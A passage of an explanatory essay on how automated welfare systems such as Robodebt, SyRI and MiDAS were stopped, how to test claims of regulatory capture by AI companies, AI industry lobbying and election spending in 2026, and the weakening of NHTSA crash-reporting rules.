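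Officials knew in early 2015 that they might need Parliament's approval, but Cabinet received a proposal falsely stating that the way of assessing income would not change. The commission thought that a law to permit averaging "would certainly have encountered parliamentary and public opposition". A public debate about averaging people's income would have exposed the flaw before anyone received a letter. Robodebt is therefore unusually good evidence that the missing authorisation mattered.

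The overseers had some of the powers they needed but could not stop Robodebt. The Ombudsman could inspect the scheme and recommend changes, but depended on the departments for an honest account. He decided not to question the scheme's legality, and his April 2017 report concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The weak inspection may have prolonged Robodebt by giving ministers an independent endorsement they could not otherwise have obtained.

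The tribunal could cancel a debt, but its first-level decisions were unpublished and did not bind the agency in other cases. The agency could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level for a clearer answer on the law. It accepted each loss instead, so a claimant could win without helping anyone else. When Madeleine Masterton brought the first Federal Court challenge, the agency similarly tried to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging, by recalculating her debt as zero.

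Voters did not stop the scheme either. Scott Morrison, who had approved work on it as social services minister in 2015, led the governing coalition to victory in the May 2019 election, more than two years after the first reports of false debts. Most voters had never received a false debt. Ministers had also presented the scheme as protecting taxpayers from cheats. The commission called this "easy populism" and heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny. Many people who supported the scheme on that basis probably assumed the debts were real.

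### How Robodebt ended, and what it cost

Amato's case forced the government to back down. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged tax data without other evidence, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. Later that month the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that such data could not establish Amato's debt. The government stopped the whole scheme without a judge's order, because its most senior legal adviser had concluded that the central calculation was indefensible.

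Victims began a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would certainly lose the claim for repayment of the money it had collected. Ministers then promised to refund payments and cancel unpaid debts. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs.

The judge who approved the Robodebt settlement called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). But he saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought incompetence more likely than conspiracy. Two years later, a royal commission used its powers to obtain more than 958,000 government documents and found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. The judge's view was reasonable given the evidence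 he had, so the difference shows how much an overseer's conclusions can depend on its power to demand documents.

The new evidence let victims reopen the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and harmed people. The allegation was not tested at trial, but in June 2026 Beach set aside the main orders from 2021 and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The judgment also lets some people claim if a false debt contributed to a relative's death and the bereavement caused them a psychiatric illness.

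About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment that may bring much more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The New Daily puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion.

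The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with power to monitor and audit them. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how a system works and release its rules and algorithms to independent experts. Budget proposals would state whether they needed a new law, and officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The commission also recommended consulting welfare organisations before changing the benefits system, which would let claimants be heard but not let them refuse the changes.

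The government accepted most of the recommendations, at least in principle, and replaced the tribunal with a new one in 2024. It has been slower to limit its power to collect old debts. Australia abolished a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts in 2016, just as Robodebt was expanding, and the commission recommended restoring it. The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* reports that Legal Aid NSW, a public legal service, was still calling for the limit after a later High Court ruling.

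That ruling concerned a different error, which affected far more people. Klapdor explains in *Miscalculation* that when a worker's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, officials often spread the pay across both, although the law did not allow it. In one hypothetical case, this creates a false overpayment of A$62.70. The practice dates to at least 1991, long before Robodebt, and may have distorted 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people.

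Agencies knew of the problem by early 2021, but the public learned that the practice was unlawful only in August 2023, when the Ombudsman published a statement. Two years later the government announced payments of up to A$600 and a law to provide "legal clarity" for the old practice. The government acknowledged the error through the payments, but the law looks like retrospective authorisation. Robodebt led to a royal commission and this more widespread error did not, probably because Robodebt caused much greater harm to individuals.

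### Two Dutch cases that people often merge

The Netherlands had two welfare scandals involving software at about the same time, and some accounts treat them as one. The tax authority ran the system in the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government. The social affairs ministry was responsible for SyRI, which a court stopped in a ruling that did not concern childcare benefits.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with high scores. The model counted whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one factor, so foreign parents were more likely to be investigated. The tax authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the fee, and families could owe tens of thousands of euros.

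The software here helped to choose which parents would face a ruinous rule that officials were already applying, whereas Robodebt's software calculated false debts. A fairer model would have spread the suffering more evenly without reducing it much.

Parliament shared the blame, because its members had demanded a crackdown in 2013 after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits. The country's highest administrative court also accepted the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the parents, journalists and two persistent members of parliament exposed what was happening. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party still won the most seats in the March 2021 election.

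By then the tax authority had stopped using the model. The government offered victims at least €30,000 each and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. It also planned to pay childcare providers directly to avoid the problem, but has repeatedly postponed the change.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined work, tax, benefits, housing and other records to identify people for fraud investigations. Local authorities and national agencies used it in selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods. Residents learned that the system had flagged them only if an investigation followed, and the government kept the risk model secret. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued.

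On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether it was fair or proportionate. The government did not appeal.

SyRI does not fit well with the idea that missing consent leads to withdrawal. Parliament had authorised it by law, so the people affected had consented through their representatives, though only weakly, because members approved the bill without a debate. The court stopped SyRI because the law contained too few safeguards. Robodebt ran for almost as long, although no law permitted its income averaging.

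### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' records and could accuse someone of fraud without staff looking at the case. It sometimes spread quarterly wages evenly over every week, much as Robodebt spread annual pay. The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud.

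The consequences were more severe than in Australia. Michigan charged a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe more than $5,000. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds. Some of the accused went bankrupt.

In April 2015 several claimants and a trade union sued in a federal court. A few months later the agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud. It then reviewed about 22,000 of those findings and found that 93% were wrong. In total, the agency falsely accused about 40,000 people.

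The agency kept MiDAS for other work but gave decisions about fraud back to its staff. Michigan reduced the penalty in 2017. The accused waited much longer for compensation, because the state argued first that they had sued too late and then that they could not seek money for a breach of the state constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the second argument in 2022, and the state settled for $20 million.

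Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automating Public Services* that both MiDAS and Robodebt made people prove their innocence. This helps explain why the two systems produced so many false debts. A claimant who had moved house, lost a payslip or did not understand the letter could not correct the error, and the agency counted the resulting debt as money recovered.

| System | People affected | From launch to stop | Who stopped it | What replaced it |
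|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 with false or unproven debts | July 2015 to November 2019 | The government, when it expected to lose in court | Debts needed evidence besides averaged pay |
| Dutch childcare benefit model | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims of the wider scandal | 2013 to about 2020 | The tax authority, under pressure from journalists and parliament | Compensation, and a delayed plan to pay providers directly |
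| SyRI | Residents of selected neighbourhoods, with no reliable total | 2014 to February 2020 | A court | No direct replacement, but a later law on data sharing |
| MiDAS fraud findings | About 40,000 falsely accused | October 2013 to 2015 | The agency, during a federal lawsuit | Decisions by staff, and lower penalties |

Michigan's agency stopped its automated findings within about two years, while the other three systems lasted more than four. California's DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after a single serious injury. A robotaxi accident happens in public and has an obvious victim, whereas each false debt arrived in a private letter, and the recipient could easily believe the mistake was their own. The DMV was also independent of the company it regulated, while the welfare agencies were running their own systems and counting on the savings.

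### New powers after the scandals

Governments continued to use data to find benefit fraud. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law that lets public bodies, and in some cases private companies, pool personal data in partnerships against organised crime, financial crime and other complex problems. Critics called it "Super SyRI". The comparison is partly fair, because the law permits large-scale sharing and analysis of sensitive records. But the law names the partnerships and their purposes, requires more supervision than the SyRI law did, and is not mainly about benefit fraud.

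Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the benefits department require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the eligibility rules, for example by holding too much in savings. The department can also take money directly from the accounts of people who refuse to pay their debts.

Unlike Robodebt's designers, British ministers asked Parliament for the power before they used it. The data also fit the rule better, because a bank balance comes close to measuring whether someone has exceeded a savings limit, whereas Robodebt relied on annual pay, which does not measure fortnightly income. False matches will still happen, such as when a claimant looks after money for a relative. The department has promised that a person will make every decision about benefits, but that will protect few claimants if staff approve matches without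 checking them. An independent reviewer must also report on how the department uses the power.

Sweden's social insurance agency also ignored a warning about its system. From 2013 it used machine learning to select claims by parents who had stayed at home with a sick child. In 2018 a government inspectorate reported that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model. In November 2024 the journalists' organisation Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an investigation showing that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. The agency suspended the model in 2025, while the country's data protection authority was examining it.

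The inspectorate and the journalists made similar criticisms, but the agency acted only after the journalists had made theirs and a regulator with the power to order changes had become involved. The public scandal may therefore have prompted action that the evidence alone could not, but the available facts do not show whether the publicity or the regulator mattered more.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these harms with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer examination. City officials left out nationality and gender, tested the model for bias, paid for an outside review and consulted the Participation Council, which represents benefit claimants. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted its training data.

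The Participation Council opposed the project. Its members objected to treating claimants as suspects, which even a fairer model would do. The city still piloted the corrected model in 2023 on about 1,600 applications. The model showed new biases, this time against Dutch citizens and women, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the pilot and dropped the model.

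Smart Check is the only one of these systems whose operator consulted claimants' representatives first, but the representatives had no power to refuse it. Poor results ended the project, and the council's opposition perhaps made it easier to abandon. If Smart Check had performed well, officials would have had to choose between the results and the objections. Because the pilot was small, the city could drop the model without refunding anyone, as Collingridge would have recommended.

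### How often governments withdraw a system

Four scandals and a failed pilot cannot show how automated systems usually end. Redden and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out. They found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents.

| When the 61 cancellations happened | Number |
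|---|---|
| After the system was in use | 31 |
| By a ban or moratorium in advance | 18 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| During development | 3 |

Many of the advance bans concerned police facial recognition. Some may not have been in advance, because police could already have been trying the technology without the public's knowledge. Twelve of the 61 systems concerned welfare and benefit fraud.

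Redden and colleagues also recorded the factors that contributed to each decision, allowing more than one per system. Officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society groups in 26, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. The effectiveness figure suggests that agencies withdrew many systems partly because they did not work as intended. A system that harmed claimants but saved money would have been harder to remove.

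Of the 19 cases of legal action, nine were bans passed by city councils rather than lawsuits. Six of the 19 concerned welfare, which implies that legal action contributed to about half of the welfare cancellations. That fits the experience of Australia and Michigan, where claimants had little political influence but could show a judge that the agency had broken the law.

These figures don't show how likely a harmful system is to be withdrawn, because few of the governments kept public registers and nobody knows how many systems they were using. The 61 cancellations would be about 30% of 200 systems, but only about 3% of 2,000. Withdrawal would be a normal part of oversight in the first case and rare in the second. The researchers acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, so the true share could also be higher.

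Searching news reports to find the systems also affects the explanations for their cancellation, because the search is more likely to find systems that journalists investigated than ones an agency quietly switched off. Media investigations therefore probably contributed to a smaller share of all cancellations than 24 in 61.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and governments around the world. In 24 of them, an organisation abandoned the system. The researchers deliberately chose varied cases with plenty of public information, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. This is a reasonable way to study how campaigns work, but the 60% success rate is not a reliable estimate of how often they succeed. The sample was unlikely to include campaigns that attracted no coverage, and it leaves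 out systems that nobody campaigned against because the public had never heard of them.

The study describes six phases in campaigns against harmful automated systems: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People discover a problem, gather evidence about its cause and spread the news. They then argue with the organisation responsible until it decides what to do. In the last phase, the system ends. Campaigns can return to earlier phases or stall. In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut some disabled people's home care hours, and it took three years and a state court's ruling to remove it. Jordan was still using an algorithm to allocate cash payments to poor families, despite criticism, when the study appeared.

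Robodebt passed through the first three phases within months. By January 2017, claimants, journalists and welfare organisations had publicly explained the averaging error. Robodebt then spent almost three years in dialogue, as officials answered each criticism without changing the calculation. More publicity might not have shortened that period much, because the process lacked a body that could compel a decision.

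Testing whether publicity or legal action leads to withdrawal would require the same information about systems that governments kept. Suppose there were 2,000 systems, and journalists had investigated 24 of the 61 that governments cancelled and 100 of the 1,939 that they kept. Governments would then have cancelled 19% of the 124 investigated systems and 2% of the other 1,876. If journalists had instead investigated 763 of the systems that governments kept, the cancellation rate would be about 3% whether or not a system had been investigated. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, which could supply these figures if agencies also recorded the systems they had stopped using.

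## Industry influence, and how to tell whether it is capture

Companies had little to do with Robodebt. Australian officials devised its income averaging and ministers defended it, so a government can adopt a harmful policy without pressure from industry. Robotaxis and facial recognition are different because private companies make them and profit from permissive rules. When officials decide in a company's favour, critics often call it regulatory capture, but the decision alone does not prove capture.

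### What industries want from regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. Only the state can lawfully compel people, and an industry can use that power to keep new competitors out. Stigler thought established companies would usually prefer this to a cash subsidy, because new companies could enter the industry and claim a share of the cash. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

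Stigler's statistical evidence was less convincing. In the early 1930s, American states where trains carried freight over longer distances, and so competed less with trucks, set looser weight limits for trucks. He attributed this pattern to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, offer an innocent explanation. Freight may travel further in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck also endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

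Companies may also want weak rules, or none. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call this "corrosive" capture and think it is probably now more common than the kind Stigler described. An AI company could seek either kind, for example by supporting a licence that smaller rivals cannot afford, or a federal law that stops cities from refusing its service.

Capture also varies in strength. If B is the benefit of a regulation, K is its cost and C is the loss that capture causes, then

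net benefit = B − K − C

Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation, and strong if it would be better off without it. Suppose a rule on reporting robotaxi crashes would bring benefits worth $10 million a year and cost $4 million, but lobbyists get parts worth $3 million a year removed. The remaining rule is still worth $3 million a year, so repealing it would leave the public worse off. If the lobbyists' changes had cost the public $7 million a year, repeal would leave it better off. People who allege capture often want to abolish the regulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

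### A test in four steps

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Their standard of proof becomes a four-step test if ruling out other causes counts as a separate step:

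1. State what the public interest requires, precisely enough for someone to prove the statement wrong.
2. Show that the policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry worked for this change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.
4. Rule out other causes, such as public support, legal limits or the officials' own preferences.

Researchers who looked for other causes have overturned a famous example of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to give broadcasters more of the radio spectrum, and scholars often blamed established stations that wanted to limit competition. Research that Moss and Carpenter summarise found no evidence of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the refusal.

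Evidence of what an industry hoped for is not enough to prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the federal railway regulator. The regulator satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", he wrote, but its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one interested observer expected the regulator to do.

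Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would instead presume capture when an agency consistently adopts health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies proposed. Such a pattern is a good reason to investigate, especially since companies can lobby in private, but some of the companies' proposals may have been the best available. There is also no agreement on how much bias amounts to capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* asks whether one slightly weakened rule or one missed inspection would be enough.

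### A robotaxi rule and a facial recognition contract

The test can be applied to California's 2026 emergency-zone rule for driverless cars, which the DMV redrafted after commenters objected. AB 1777, the state law behind the rule, gives a workable statement of the public interest, which is that emergency crews should be able to clear driverless cars out of their way. It is less clear that the DMV departed from that interest. The commenters had argued that the draft went further than AB 1777, so the change may have brought the rule closer to what elected representatives had approved. The objections may well have caused the change, but so may the DMV's wish to avoid losing a lawsuit. The regulations also require more data from companies and let the DMV restrict their permits, which an industry that controlled the agency would be unlikely to choose.

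This looks more like ordinary consultation than capture. Proving capture would take evidence that is not in the public record, such as the DMV's internal legal advice and notes of its meetings with companies.

The CPUC's 2023 vote to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco invites more suspicion. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners who voted for it, had previously worked as a lawyer for Cruise. Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of evidence to a son's quarrel with his father a few days before the father is murdered. Detectives should question the son, but the quarrel alone is not enough to convict him. A commissioner might have voted the same way because they sincerely believed driverless cars would save lives. Moss and Carpenter call it "cultural capture" when regulators adopt an industry's worldview and think they are serving the public by acting on it.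 But such a belief may also be correct, and the insurers' later study of Waymo's crashes partly supports this one.

It is hard to tell whether IBM's 2023 contract to build a biometric system for the Home Office involved capture, partly because the public interest is hard to define. Parliament had passed no law on police use of facial recognition, so there is no purpose approved by Parliament against which to judge the purchase. The Home Office also had its own reasons for buying such technology, so IBM may not have needed to persuade it. To demonstrate capture, an investigator would have to show, for example, that IBM had shaped the department's requirements in its own favour and against the public interest.

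Capture is harder to prove when AI is deployed without public consent. Legislative debate usually leaves a record of what a system is for, so when officials skip that debate, there is much less to judge them by.

### Studies of influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts from government, research and civil society. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. They gave the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that officials consider, in 15 interviews. They named advocacy, such as private meetings with officials, in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. They identified donations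 and gifts as important in only four.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. One of the three said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. They might therefore have disagreed about whether a particular policy served the public interest.

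The counts show how many experts considered a method important in early 2024, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The researchers also found some interviewees through their own contacts, so a different group might have given different answers.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kinds were claims that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws, such as privacy and copyright law.

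Coding news articles in this way can show what journalists reported, but it cannot prove that a company changed a policy. An executive who says a rule will stifle innovation may be right, or may be wrong and lose the argument. A company that breaks privacy law hasn't necessarily influenced a regulator. The total of 249 also does not show how common these practices are, because the articles came from periods when governments were negotiating over AI and companies had particular reason to lobby. Showing that companies were unusually active would require a similar count of campaigners' attempts to influence the same decisions.

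In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the narrower idea that companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else. They collected responses to 40 proposed AI regulations and requests for information from ten US federal agencies, then extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university's comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Civil society organisations cited more than twice as many as businesses.

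About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but universities and campaigners also cited their own. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organisations.

The results count against the idea that businesses capture regulators through public comments alone. However, a company may persuade an agency with a single table of its own data, which would hardly change a count of citations. Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether the agencies changed their policies in response, and they note that companies have other advantages, including lobbying and media access.

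The researchers excluded more than 10,000 comments whose attachments were under two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. This was sensible in a study of evidence, but it left out most of the ordinary people who had commented. An agency that gives the most weight to data and technical detail will tend to discount ordinary people's comments too, even if no company has influenced it.

### Lobbying and election spending

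The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. Their interviewees also described Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company.

Lobbying does not always succeed, as Waymo found in New York. The industry also put large sums into the 2026 American elections. The best-known group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts but cannot give directly to candidates). It and its affiliated groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (NOTUS, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s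 Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026), the group's backers want a Congress that supports lighter regulation.

The results were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported three early victories. Guardrails Alliance (2026), a campaign site, lists spending by AI-aligned groups up to May. The newsletter Citation Needed tracks direct contributions from AI companies and executives.

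| Contest in 2026 | AI-related money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican House primaries in Texas and North Carolina | At least $500,000 for each candidate | All three won |
| Illinois 8th district, Democratic primary | $1.14 million for Melissa Bean | Won |
| Illinois 2nd district, Democratic primary | $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Lost |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $4.16 million for Alex Bores and $2.86 million against him | Lost |
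| Iowa 3rd district, general election | $146,751 in direct contributions to Zach Nunn | Lost |

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against treating the defeat of Bores, who supported stronger AI safety rules, as a simple victory for super PAC money. By May, AI-aligned groups had spent more for him than against him. Nunn was a Republican in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which probably mattered more than his donors.

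The victories are also weak evidence of influence. The three Republicans were running in safe seats, and donors who want access to Congress have good reason to back likely winners. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that some of the advertisements AI groups paid for did not mention AI. Voters who chose a candidate because of such an advertisement have not agreed to lighter AI regulation, though their votes may help bring it about.

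### Who is capturing whom

In late 2026, people on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation accused each other's allies of capture. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed federal legislation that would let the government block risky training of AI models. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggests that leading companies may want rules to block new competitors.

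Even a useful rule can favour large companies over small ones. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug testing, which protects patients but costs small companies proportionately more. Similarly, if every AI developer had to pay $5 million a year for a safety audit, the fee would take 0.5% of a $1 billion budget but half of a $10 million one. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench established companies, and favours relying more on general law and the courts. Sacks also prefers to hold developers accountable through product liability rather than an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

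Birhane and colleagues, by contrast, treat resistance to regulation as the main sign of capture. They would count the claim that rules stifle innovation as an example, and many critics of Amodei's plan believe something close to that claim.

Neither accusation passes the four-step test. Amodei's plan is a proposal, so it has not moved any policy away from the public interest. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that the industry's earlier requests for rules had met stubborn resistance in Washington, which would be unlikely if the companies controlled it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though sceptical of a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

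Officials who oppose new rules may also have reached that view without the industry's help. Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). If he believes this, capture isn't needed to explain his position, although industry arguments may have helped persuade him.

The details of a law would be better evidence of capture than the motives people attribute to each other. An audit requirement that applied only to the largest developers would do little to protect them from small rivals. A law that merely required what those developers already did would cost them almost nothing and might burden everyone else. Comparing companies' public statements with their private lobbying would also help, since many support regulation much less in private, according to Wei and colleagues. Noah (2026), in *There’s a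 Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it. This is sensible, though any regulator would still need the companies' help.

### Why regulators need the industry's knowledge

AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders cannot easily discover. The DMV needed Cruise's own video to find out what its car had done to the injured pedestrian. A regulator that refused to deal with companies would write worse rules and might not notice when a company broke them.

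Regulators who depend on industry for specialised information can look biased even when they are fair. Moss and Carpenter describe research by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who shows that this dependence may lead officials pursuing the public interest to make decisions that favour industry. Such decisions may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

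Companies can exploit the same dependence. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about former senior officials who appeared at a hearing on behalf of a cryptocurrency exchange and mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer. Other interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

An agency can reduce the risk of capture by finding expertise outside the industry. Wei and colleagues recommend developing technical knowledge in government and civil society and funding AI research independently of companies. Moss and Carpenter suggest appointing staff as "devil's advocates" to argue against the agency's preferred decision. Legally requiring companies to hand over data would also help, because they could no longer choose which facts the regulator sees.

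### Whether public distrust makes capture harder

Distrust should make capture harder when it leads people to watch what officials do. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of American mine safety in which public attention and changes of political leadership affected enforcement in ways that industry influence could not explain. Public attention may limit the AI industry's influence too. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI executives are becoming a political liability in Washington, and politicians who want to distance themselves from an industry are less likely to do it an obvious favour. The industry's election spending may have made its executives more of a liability by drawing voters' attention to AI.

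But a system can lack consent without attracting attention. Hardly anyone outside the agencies knew how welfare software worked, so public disapproval could not restrain the officials or contractors responsible for it. Officials also depend more on a company that launches its system before a law exists, because only the company has records of how the system performs on real streets. These conditions make capture easier, regardless of public opinion.

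Public attention is therefore likely to matter more than consent, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics implies. Waymo's prominent defeat in New York fits that account. California's obscure emergency-zone rule would also fit, but only if the DMV's change turned out to harm the public.

If people stop asking for rules once they have a regulator, as Wlezien's thermostatic model would predict, an industry could benefit in the way Olney's letter suggests. The industry would gain most from a regulator that had impressive powers on paper but rarely used them.

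## Oversight that weakens while the rules stay in place

Olney expected the railway regulator's supervision to be nominal from the start. An overseer that starts with real powers can also become much less effective without anyone repealing a rule. Its workload may grow while its staff and budget do not. Officials may raise the threshold above which companies must report accidents, grant more exemptions, or keep delaying when a rule takes effect. Where the law requires a person to check a computer's decisions, that person may approve nearly all of them.

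### Policy drift

The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the term "policy drift" for changes in a policy's effects without much change to the policy itself. For example, a minimum wage that does not rise with prices buys less each year although the law stays the same. Hacker thought drift was often deliberate. Politicians who want to shrink a popular programme may find it safer to block updates than to propose repeal.

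In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen treat drift as one of several ways institutions change gradually. Another is "layering", in which officials add new rules around an old one until the additions matter more than the original. A robotaxi fleet outgrowing an unchanged inspectorate is drift, while a growing set of exemptions from an old vehicle standard is layering. Layering is easier to challenge because each exemption is a dated decision signed by an official.

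Dismissing inspectors and raising a reporting threshold are decisions made openly, so neither is drift in Hacker's sense. But like drift, either can make a rule achieve less while it keeps its name and legal force.

### Which crashes no longer need reporting

The main American example is NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, as in a robotaxi, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a human driver to keep watching the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

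NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, issued in 2023, covered every crash involving an automated driving system and the more serious crashes involving driver assistance. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* replaced it on 16 June 2025. Five hypothetical crashes show how the two orders differ.

| Crash | 2023 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $800 of damage and no injuries | Monthly report | No report |
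| A robotaxi bumps another car, causing $800 of damage and no injuries | Monthly report | Monthly report |
| A car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $1,500 of damage and no injuries | Monthly report | Monthly report |
| A car using driver assistance hits a barrier and needs a tow, but no airbag opens and nobody goes to hospital | Report within five days | No report |
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian, who goes to hospital | Report within one day, and an update on the tenth | Report within five days |

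The first row matters most when the robotaxi helped to cause the crash. Suppose a software fault makes a company's cars brake for no reason, and 50 times in a month a driver behind bumps into one, causing $800 of damage each time. The 2023 order would have produced 50 reports. The current one might produce none, because the robotaxi did not strike anything and the damage was below $1,000. The company estimates the damage itself. Repairs to a car covered in sensors often cost more than $1,000, though, so NHTSA would probably still hear about some of these crashes.

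NHTSA defended the changes in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It had reviewed thousands of reports and found that minor bumps were less likely to reveal a defect. It also receives complaints from car owners, and manufacturers must still tell it about any safety defect they find. The defence is reasonable for robotaxis. The insurers' researchers judged most of the incidents they read too minor to justify calling the police, and no information is lost when companies with nothing to report stop filing monthly reports.

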